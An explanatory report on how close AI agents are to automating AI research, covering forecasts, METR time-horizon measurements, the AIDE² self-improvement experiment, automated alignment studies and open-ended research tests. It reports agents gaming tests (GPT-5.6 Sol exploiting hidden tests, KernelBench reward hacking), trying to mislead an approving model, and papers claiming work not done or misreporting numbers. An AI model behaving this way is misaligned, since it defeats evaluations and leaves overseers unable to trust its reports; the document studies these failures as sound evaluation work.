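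All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this milestone, which comes later than an automated coder, roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Lifland's median estimate for reaching it was still about 2030.

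The table lists their main methods. Research taste means the ability to judge which experiments are worth running.

| What the forecasters extend | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Improvement in AI systems' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
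| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows automation to speed up further automation. The date moved later when the forecasters also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the predicted month.

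These methods aren't independent. The evidence that most influenced the authors was METR's heavily redacted report on a single company. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A speed-up of 1.3 would still mean that progress had accelerated, but it would justify much less of the revision. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

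Other forecasters reacted differently to the same news. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast their research was moving. That would make much of the November shift a late response to evidence people already had. Naam, also writing after METR's report, argues that forecasts of this kind are far too aggressive.

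### A panel that expects a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a large panel of experts about AI, along with superforecasters, who have unusually accurate prediction records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reported a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

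Under the institute's definition, an AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could take over machine-learning research long before it outperformed good lawyers and accountants, so this forecast doesn't directly contradict the prediction of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

A better comparison is with another of the AI Futures Project's milestones, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The project's forecasters give this a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The panel gives an 80% chance of arrival by 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although medians taken from a group don't multiply exactly. The two groups therefore give comparable probabilities to comparable events, but for dates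 more than twenty years apart, and differences in definition can't explain a gap that large.

Part of the explanation is probably that the AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, while the panel's answers can allow for wars, regulation and shortages. The panel also answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect METR's November findings. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

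### Long tasks, coin flips and real work

METR's task collection has few of the long tasks that matter most to forecasters. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and a handful of the longest tasks can determine the result. A month-long horizon estimated this way is weak evidence of how models perform on month-long tasks.

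METR has responded by adding longer tasks in January and November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November additions include more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. This helps, but good human baselines for such tasks are expensive. Having three people attempt each of 20 month-long tasks would mean paying for five years of skilled work. Estimating the times is cheaper, but it makes the scale depend partly on guesses.

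Critics also object to the 50% success threshold, since few employers would keep someone who fails half the time. This matters less when results are easy to check. If an agent has a 50% chance on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 87.5%, which is good enough if a test can identify the successful one. But a project of ten steps that must all succeed would work only about once in a thousand tries at 50% per step, and about one time in nine at 80%. Unsupervised research is more like the ten-step project. In the earlier example, requiring 80% delays the forecast date by two doublings, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the trend.

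Naam's more damaging objection is that the horizon is far shorter on real work. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, using figures the companies published on their own staff's use of AI. The OpenAI number already includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

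OpenAI's published success rates illustrate the gap. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If we treat these as three-hour and six-hour tasks, a logistic curve through the two points gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours and 80% at about 17 minutes. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two points, but it is close to Naam's.

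A forecaster can reply that a constant gap only delays the date. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. The success rates at OpenAI are also rising quickly, from 23% and 13% in March. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, the forecasters are extrapolating the wrong trend. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. If staff gave each new model harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while the models got much better.

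The horizon also varies by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer for software tasks that are easy to check, and two to three times shorter for AI companies' internal tasks.

### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same control program. In some attempts, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

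| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each row scores the same attempts under a different rule. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which would be about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling and 32 months at seven. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's estimate is lower than Claude Mythos Preview's. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is already above 167 hours, the month of work that the earlier calculation put in 2027 or 2028.

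None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting an exploit as a success credits the model with an ability it didn't show. Counting it as a failure can underestimate the model, which might have solved the task if the shortcut hadn't been there. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that best measure a strong model's ability, which is why the upper end of the middle estimate is more than five work-years.

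METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI R&D, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. That safety judgement was reasonable, but forecasters can't use it to check whether the trend is continuing, because METR relied on the trend to reach it.

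## How agent builders and safety researchers use the results in their own work

Agent builders try to raise benchmark scores, while forecasters would like scores that nobody has tried too hard to raise, because otherwise the trend is a poor guide to anything beyond the benchmark. Builders use the scores to decide which changes to an agent to keep, and some now let a second agent propose the changes. Safety researchers have started to work in a similar way with tests of how models behave, partly to find out how much of their own research AI can do.

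### A score as a selection rule

Builders improve an agent's control program by changing it, running the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same budget, and keeping whichever scores higher. After many rounds, the agent suits the benchmark, but whether it suits other tasks depends on how closely the benchmark resembles real work.

Foster and colleagues used AIRS-Bench to test changes to Meta's research agent. The unmodified agent averaged 0.684. The team then had it write 15 candidates for each next step, and a language model picked the most promising one by reading them. That raised the score to 0.711, and adding pilot experiments raised it to 0.729. To find out how much a better choice could ever gain, the researchers also ran every candidate and took the one with the best validation score, without charging the agent for the extra computing time. This impractical version scored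 0.748, so the pilot experiments captured about 70% of the possible gain:

(0.729 − 0.684) / (0.748 − 0.684) ≈ 0.70

A builder can conclude that the next big improvement probably has to come from somewhere else, such as better candidates.

Luck can mislead a builder who tries many changes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 changes all make no difference, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the 100 will on average score about 0.025 too high, so the builder would keep a useless change and report progress. Running each version several times makes this mistake less likely, and testing the winner on new tasks can expose it.

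### The AIDE² experiment

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let AI run the whole process. They work at Weco AI, a company that makes research agents, and their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task and tries to raise a score that it can see. Once it has spent a fixed sum of money, it submits one solution, which a grader scores on private data. In the outer loop, another agent reads the code and grades of the earlier versions and rewrites the best one so far. The rewrite replaces that version only if its grade is higher:

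grade = average private score over all the selection tasks

The selection tasks cover machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improving the control programs of other AI systems.

About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best version on the visible scores. Selecting on those scores alone, without the private data, would have let those changes through.

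The team compared four agents. AIDE 0, the starting point, is a pared-down version of an older Weco agent that did well on MLE-bench. Over eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. AIDE 47 and AIDE 85 were the 47th and 85th proposals, and the fifth and seventh to be accepted. AIDE-human is Weco's production agent, which the company's engineers developed over two years.

On the selection benchmark, the best grade rose from 0.703 for AIDE 0 to 0.778 for AIDE 85, compared with 0.749 for AIDE-human. Two other runs of the system also made progress but accepted only two and four rewrites. The system picks the highest grades, so those grades are probably somewhat too high. The team therefore also tested the agents on benchmarks not used for selection.

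| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench | Reward hacking on KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE 0 | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 55% |
| AIDE 47 | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 39% |
| AIDE 85 | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 32% |
| AIDE-human | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 | 39% |

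Higher scores are better except in the last column, and the ± figures are standard errors. The team used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems from programming contests. The MLE-bench column shows the average leaderboard percentile on MLE-bench Lite. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting program.

Both rewritten agents clearly beat AIDE 0, which is good evidence that the changes help beyond the selection tasks. The comparison with Weco's engineers is less clear. AIDE 85 leads AIDE-human by about one standard error on MLE-bench and by much less than one on FML-bench. Its lead on ALE-Bench is large, but AIDE-human did no better there than AIDE 0, so the engineers' two years of work had produced no advantage on that kind of problem. On the single WeatherBench 2 task, with three runs per agent, AIDE 47 and AIDE 85 found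 much the same improvement in every run, while AIDE 0 and AIDE-human each came close to it in at most one.

The rewrites mainly changed how the agent searches and what history its prompts include. AIDE 0 always builds on its highest-scoring solution and copies its whole history into each prompt. AIDE 85 switches between five broad strategies and includes a short summary instead of the full history. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than AIDE 0's, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts cost less, so the same money buys more attempts. FML-bench limits the number of attempts rather than the cost, which may help explain why AIDE 85 and AIDE-human tie there.

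One rewrite also affected the grading. A scoring script for one of the selection tasks crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues describe the patch as a repair rather than an exploit, which seems fair. But the patch could also have raised AIDE 85's grade without making it a better researcher, and a different rewrite might have used the same access to cheat.

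### Less reward hacking, and no sign of takeoff

Selecting agents by score might favour those that cheat, so the team tested for this on KernelBench, where agents write faster versions of short GPU programs. Each agent first optimised a program for a speed test that it could see. The researchers then put the program into the training code of a real model and measured its speed again. They counted a result as reward hacking if the program was at least slightly faster in the visible test but then crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up in training.

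The rate fell from 55% for AIDE 0 to 32% for AIDE 85, although the selection rule didn't measure it. The test used 38 combinations of program and model, so these rates correspond to 21 and 12 cases. AIDE-human had 15, only three more than AIDE 85, which is too small a difference to show that AIDE 85 is more honest. The measure also can't distinguish a deliberate exploit from an honest program that works badly in practice. Still, the fall gives builders some reassurance that selecting on hidden scores doesn't have to make cheating worse.

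The paper calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. In the main run, however, AIDE-human did all the rewriting. Progress would compound only if the improved agents were also better at producing further improvements. The team tested this by having AIDE 47 run the outer loop. Over three runs of 50 steps, the best agents it produced averaged a grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when AIDE-human ran the loop. The researchers consider the result inconclusive because they couldn't afford enough runs to detect a modest difference.

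The gains carried over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 inside AIDE 85, while Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 inside AIDE 0. A builder can therefore sometimes gain more from a better control program than from a better model. On MLE-bench, however, AIDE 85 gave Fable 5 no clear benefit.

### Comparing search strategies

AIDE² changed many parts of the agent at once, so builders can't use its results to choose a search strategy. Zou and colleagues designed FML-bench to inform that choice. Research agents usually come with their own code editors and other tools, which can affect scores as much as the strategy does, so FML-bench gives every agent the same tools. The team ran six agents on 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and robustness. Each agent had 100 steps per task and attempted each task three times.

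The simplest strategy and the best tree search scored nearly the same overall, but their results differed greatly between tasks. The simple strategy works well on tasks where many small changes help, but gets stuck where most changes don't. The researchers therefore built an agent, AdaptiveSearch, that starts with the simple strategy and explores several branches once its results stop improving. It scored 0.208, compared with 0.193 for the tree search.

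This is a sensible design, but the evidence for it is thin. The team tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea, and its lead of 0.015 isn't much larger than the standard errors of about 0.01 that Srikanth and colleagues found for their own agents on this benchmark. They left AdaptiveSearch out of their comparison with other agents because its designers also made the benchmark. AIDE 85's score of 0.199 would have been slightly lower. (The two teams aren't fully independent, since one of the FML-bench authors works at Weco.)

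Zou and colleagues also looked for behaviour that predicts a good final score. Agents that improved early tended to finish higher, but the tree search that finished first was the slowest to make its first improvement, so a builder who stops runs that start slowly could discard the best agent. Neither the number of tokens an agent used nor the variety of solutions it tried had a significant relationship with its final score. Removing each agent's own tools made the comparison fairer, but it may have made some agents look worse than they are in normal use.

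### Training a model on research tasks

Builders can also use benchmark tasks to train the model itself. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) did this with MLE-Dojo, a collection of Kaggle competitions that extends MLE-bench. The model makes several attempts at a competition, and the training method compares each attempt with the group's average:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the group

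If four attempts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, their advantages are −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the last attempt and less likely to repeat the first.

Most of the compute goes to running the attempts, because each one has to train its own machine-learning model. Yang and colleagues reduced this compute by having a language model predict most of the scores. They ran only about 10% of the groups and used the results to correct the predictions. Training a 9-billion-parameter model this way took 349 GPU-hours, compared with 1,174 when they ran every attempt.

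On competitions it had not trained on, the model's average position rose from the 10th percentile of human entries to the 22nd. A model with 120 billion parameters reached the 21st without this training. The trained model is still far below a good competitor, but a fairly small amount of training on public tasks made up for a large difference in size. It also improved on a separate data-science benchmark, so it had learned more than the quirks of one set of tasks.

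### How much safety research can AI do?

As agents get faster, safety researchers face the question of whether safety work will speed up too. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI models can help alignment researchers as much as they help develop new models. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.) Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the experiment behind that article in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

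In a larger study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could fix ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. Anthropic's blog uses a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" is the better description because the agents worked only on problems that already had benchmarks.

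Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. They shared their results, so each agent could build on the others' work. The rules banned training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

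The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each problem, and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It then combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57, but the geometric mean is 0.4. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the method scores zero. This encourages agents to change the behaviour itself, because exploiting one test won't help them.

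The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and found that they still worked. It also tested these methods with Petri, a tool that puts models into simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they helped in almost every case.

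Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as "without degrading capabilities", but the paper claims only that they largely preserved capabilities. The team rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop on one of three tests, which covered college-level knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. These tests could have missed a small loss in those skills or a loss of some other skill.

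### Why the human comparison is indirect

Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the team then carried out the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven problems, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

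Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflated it. The agents could also test an idea, see its score and try again, while the human researchers had to submit their ideas untested. A researcher who saw an idea fail the capability check might have fixed it in an hour. In RE-Bench, by contrast, both people and agents could measure their progress as they worked.

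Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% of the gap closed by Claude and 20% by human researchers, make Claude's lead look even larger. The 85% averages the final results of several runs, each reached after many attempts, while the 20% averages six people's untested ideas. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which is a much smaller lead.

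The study is more convincing about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If agents can find promising methods cheaply, people can spend their time choosing what to measure and refining what the agents find, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

They also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents may not need a human idea to start from. But people had already chosen the problems and the benchmarks, which is much of the guidance a research project needs. Most of the agents' own ideas were also conventional. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variants of one published technique.

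In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten problems in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was optimising for Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. Production training also has to deal with many other problems.

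A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the model that approved its plans. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and a later model might hide its cheating better than these agents, which Chen and colleagues note weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

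### Why safety work is harder to score

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that success on measurable problems will carry over to the rest of alignment research. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. The researchers worry about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

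Research on AI capabilities has fewer of these tasks. Someone who wants a model to program better can train it, test it on programming problems and adjust the training. A safety researcher can't safely find out whether a model will do something harmful with real power by giving it that power. The researcher has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they reveal, and nobody has a rule for scoring that judgement.

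Combining the evidence is just as hard. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all three miss it is 0.1% if they fail independently, but 10% if a shared flaw makes them always fail together. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research could make this problem worse, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Training a model on human approval could also leave it making mainly the errors that human reviewers tend to miss.

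People make such errors too, and science usually corrects them through further experiments. If a model is dangerous enough, the correction might come only after someone has deployed it. The August study doesn't contradict this argument. Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks partly because they thought such problems were safer to automate, and they cite the argument as a reason for caution about open-ended research.

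No one has measured whether safety research is speeding up as much as capability research. Chen and colleagues suspect that safety research may lag. Their agents could try many ideas because testing each one took only half an hour of training, but some serious failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days. If every trial took a day, five agents could complete only ten trials in 48 hours. Company records like those Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose could help settle the question if companies kept separate figures for safety and capability work.

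### Publishing a test also provides a target

Anyone who publishes a research benchmark gives developers something to aim at, even if it was meant as an early warning, like RE-Bench.

Publishing benchmarks lets outsiders test new models and check companies' claims. Safety researchers can also reuse one another's work, which is why Anthropic released the control program from its August study. The leading developers have private tests, such as the internal problems OpenAI used to test GPT-5, so withholding a benchmark from the public might slow them very little while leaving everyone else less informed.

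People worried about runaway progress can point out that public tasks have already made agents better. Yang and colleagues trained models on Kaggle competitions, and Foster and colleagues used AIRS-Bench to measure their improvements to Meta's agent. Neither team needed secret tasks to show that its method worked. A method developed on a small model could also help a company with a much larger one. When discussing their results, Srikanth and colleagues list noise, cost and complexity as difficulties, but don't discuss whether success could be dangerous.

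For some benchmarks, it is too late to keep the tasks private. The Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench were public before OpenAI assembled the benchmark, so withholding it would have made the problems less convenient to use but would not have hidden them. The dispute over keeping tasks private matters more for new tasks, especially long ones that resemble a company's real research and are expensive to create.

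Benchmark authors often hide only part of a test. Zou and colleagues publish FML-bench but don't let agents see the final test data during a run. Chen and colleagues told their agents which benchmarks they would use for scoring, but showed them no examples and kept another benchmark entirely secret. These precautions make cheating harder during an evaluation, but a developer can still practise on similar tasks for months beforehand.

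Meta has released 20 AIRS-Bench tasks and withheld at least 40 others. Outsiders can't train on the withheld tasks, but Meta's researchers can use them. Foster and colleagues developed their method with records of earlier attempts at the withheld tasks, then reported results on the public ones. To keep the two sets separate, they used tasks involving images, video and audio for development and tasks involving text and tables for the final test. This separation is good experimental practice, but it also shows that an owner can use withheld tasks privately to improve its own agents. An independent evaluator with no agent to improve would have less reason to do this.

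Safety benchmarks pose a different problem, because people want developers to train models to behave better. But once a company has trained its model on a public test of deception, a good score is weaker evidence that the model is honest. Chen and colleagues found that optimising for a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised, so a model could pass that test and still deceive people elsewhere. Publishing some safety tests and keeping others private would give developers a target and let independent evaluators check whether the training had worked.

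## Do scores on set tasks predict success at open-ended research?

The agents in the previous section improved by trying changes and keeping whatever scored higher. Much research has no such score. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to abandon an idea. People in the field call this open-ended research, and they disagree about whether progress on scored tasks reliably predicts success at it.

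One side expects gains on set tasks to carry over to open-ended research. Scores on many kinds of tests have risen together, so judgement may also improve as developers build better models. Anthropic uses a version of this argument when it cites Claude's rising success rate in "open-ended" coding sessions (judged by a language model) as evidence of progress towards self-improvement.

Skeptics argue that set tasks leave out the hardest part of research, which the test's designers have already done. In RE-Bench, for example, METR chose the problems and the measure of progress. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that choosing hypotheses and recognising when to start over can't be done by making small improvements to a score.

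### Two questions from unpublished papers

A few developers have tested open-ended research by sending AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

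Kirgis and colleagues, whose core team is mostly at Princeton University, designed an alternative called a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question.

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about building an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made a model less accurate, but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy.

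For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and get reviews of its drafts from AI tools.

The authors rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1, on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

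Poor engineering wasn't the reason. The agents repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in their control program, which the team fixed. Before the runs, 9 of 11 colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

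### Where the agents went wrong

The agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests. The agent studying personality had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The agent building the alarm ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, mostly using artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never went back to them. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. A few poor tests are weak evidence about whether an idea works, so they didn't support that conclusion.

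Criticism didn't help much either. The agents' AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They usually responded by adding caveats or weakening their claims. Africa noticed that the hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded earlier ones.

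Neither agent used even half of its $3,000 budget, though both could check how much was left. They also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without reading them.

These failures fit the sceptics' argument well. On MLE-bench, an agent with a bad idea gets a bad score and tries something else. Here the agents had to work out for themselves that a whole line of work was failing, with repeated bad reviews as evidence.

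### How much two cases can show

Two rejections alone are weak evidence. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and at the 95% confidence level two failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The logs are better evidence, because both agents failed in similar ways and neither paper came close to acceptance.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems. But only a large bias would lower a good paper's score to a 1 or a 2, and the agents' own reviewer, which had no competing method, never accepted the papers either.

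Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclose this and have published the reviews, along with as many of the logs as they could without revealing an unpublished paper. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, says they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations. That would help, because someone has to decide whether a log shows poor judgement or a reasonable choice that turned out badly. The study's authors disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck in an early view.

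The team repeated the alarm task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own program, Codex, to check whether a better control program would produce better papers. They saw most of the same failures. Sol did find a real dataset to work with, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on testing hypotheses and only the last few hundred dollars on writing.

Sol might have done better with more money. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, the institute found that fixed budgets can hide what agents can do, especially on long tasks. Extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, and hardly at all where feedback was missing or late. The Opus agents left most of their money unspent, so a small budget can't explain their failures.

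The study has no human baseline, so nobody knows what a good doctoral student would have produced in the six days the agents had. The papers' original authors worked for much longer and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues reply, fairly, that they gave the agents only one question from each paper and based the computing budget on those authors' own estimates.

### Matching a human invention

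An evaluator can avoid the problem of biased graders by fixing the goal and leaving the method open. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this in its InnovationEval test. Owen and Bye (2026) report the early results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. The agents had to invent a training technique that improved a model as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) does. SDPO is a technique people recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper about it.

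Owen and Bye report the agents' results as a share of the improvement from SDPO. The best attempts reached 15%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. If SDPO raised a model's score from 50 to 70 (invented numbers), the best attempts would have raised it to 53. Owen and Bye answer the question in their title with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", as the agents can also give a false impression of their success.

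This result is less a matter of taste, since a method either improves the model or doesn't. But SDPO is a demanding standard, because researchers publish the ideas that work and nobody counts the teams that looked for a better training method that month and failed. A typical human researcher with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. SDPO is also only one invention, and the agents might do better on another.

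METR has estimated the cost of human work in a similar contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

METR then let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. If human costs stay the same, $10,000 spent on human work would yield a gain of about 4%, though METR considers the human figure very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

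The speedrun has a clear score, but the agents still did worse than people once the easy improvements were gone. So how well agents do a task depends on how many ideas fail before one works and the resources each failure uses, as well as on whether someone can measure success.

### Fifteen problems that nobody has solved

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of open research problems that gives agents a harder test of both honesty and ability. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. About half of the 15 problems have no single number to improve, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

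Nine agents each wrote a paper on every problem. A submission counts as valid only if it is honest, includes all the required files, and meets the scientist's standard for success. None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions.

Most of them, 114 submissions, failed on honesty in at least one way. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work that it hadn't. All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 had at least one of these faults, although Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant cheating by the same model. The two findings are compatible because Kirgis and colleagues were looking for agents that tried to make their results look better than they were, while Lee and colleagues also count discrepancies that may be careless. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent also had instructions to check its helpers'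 work, and it caught five cases of invented or misreported results.

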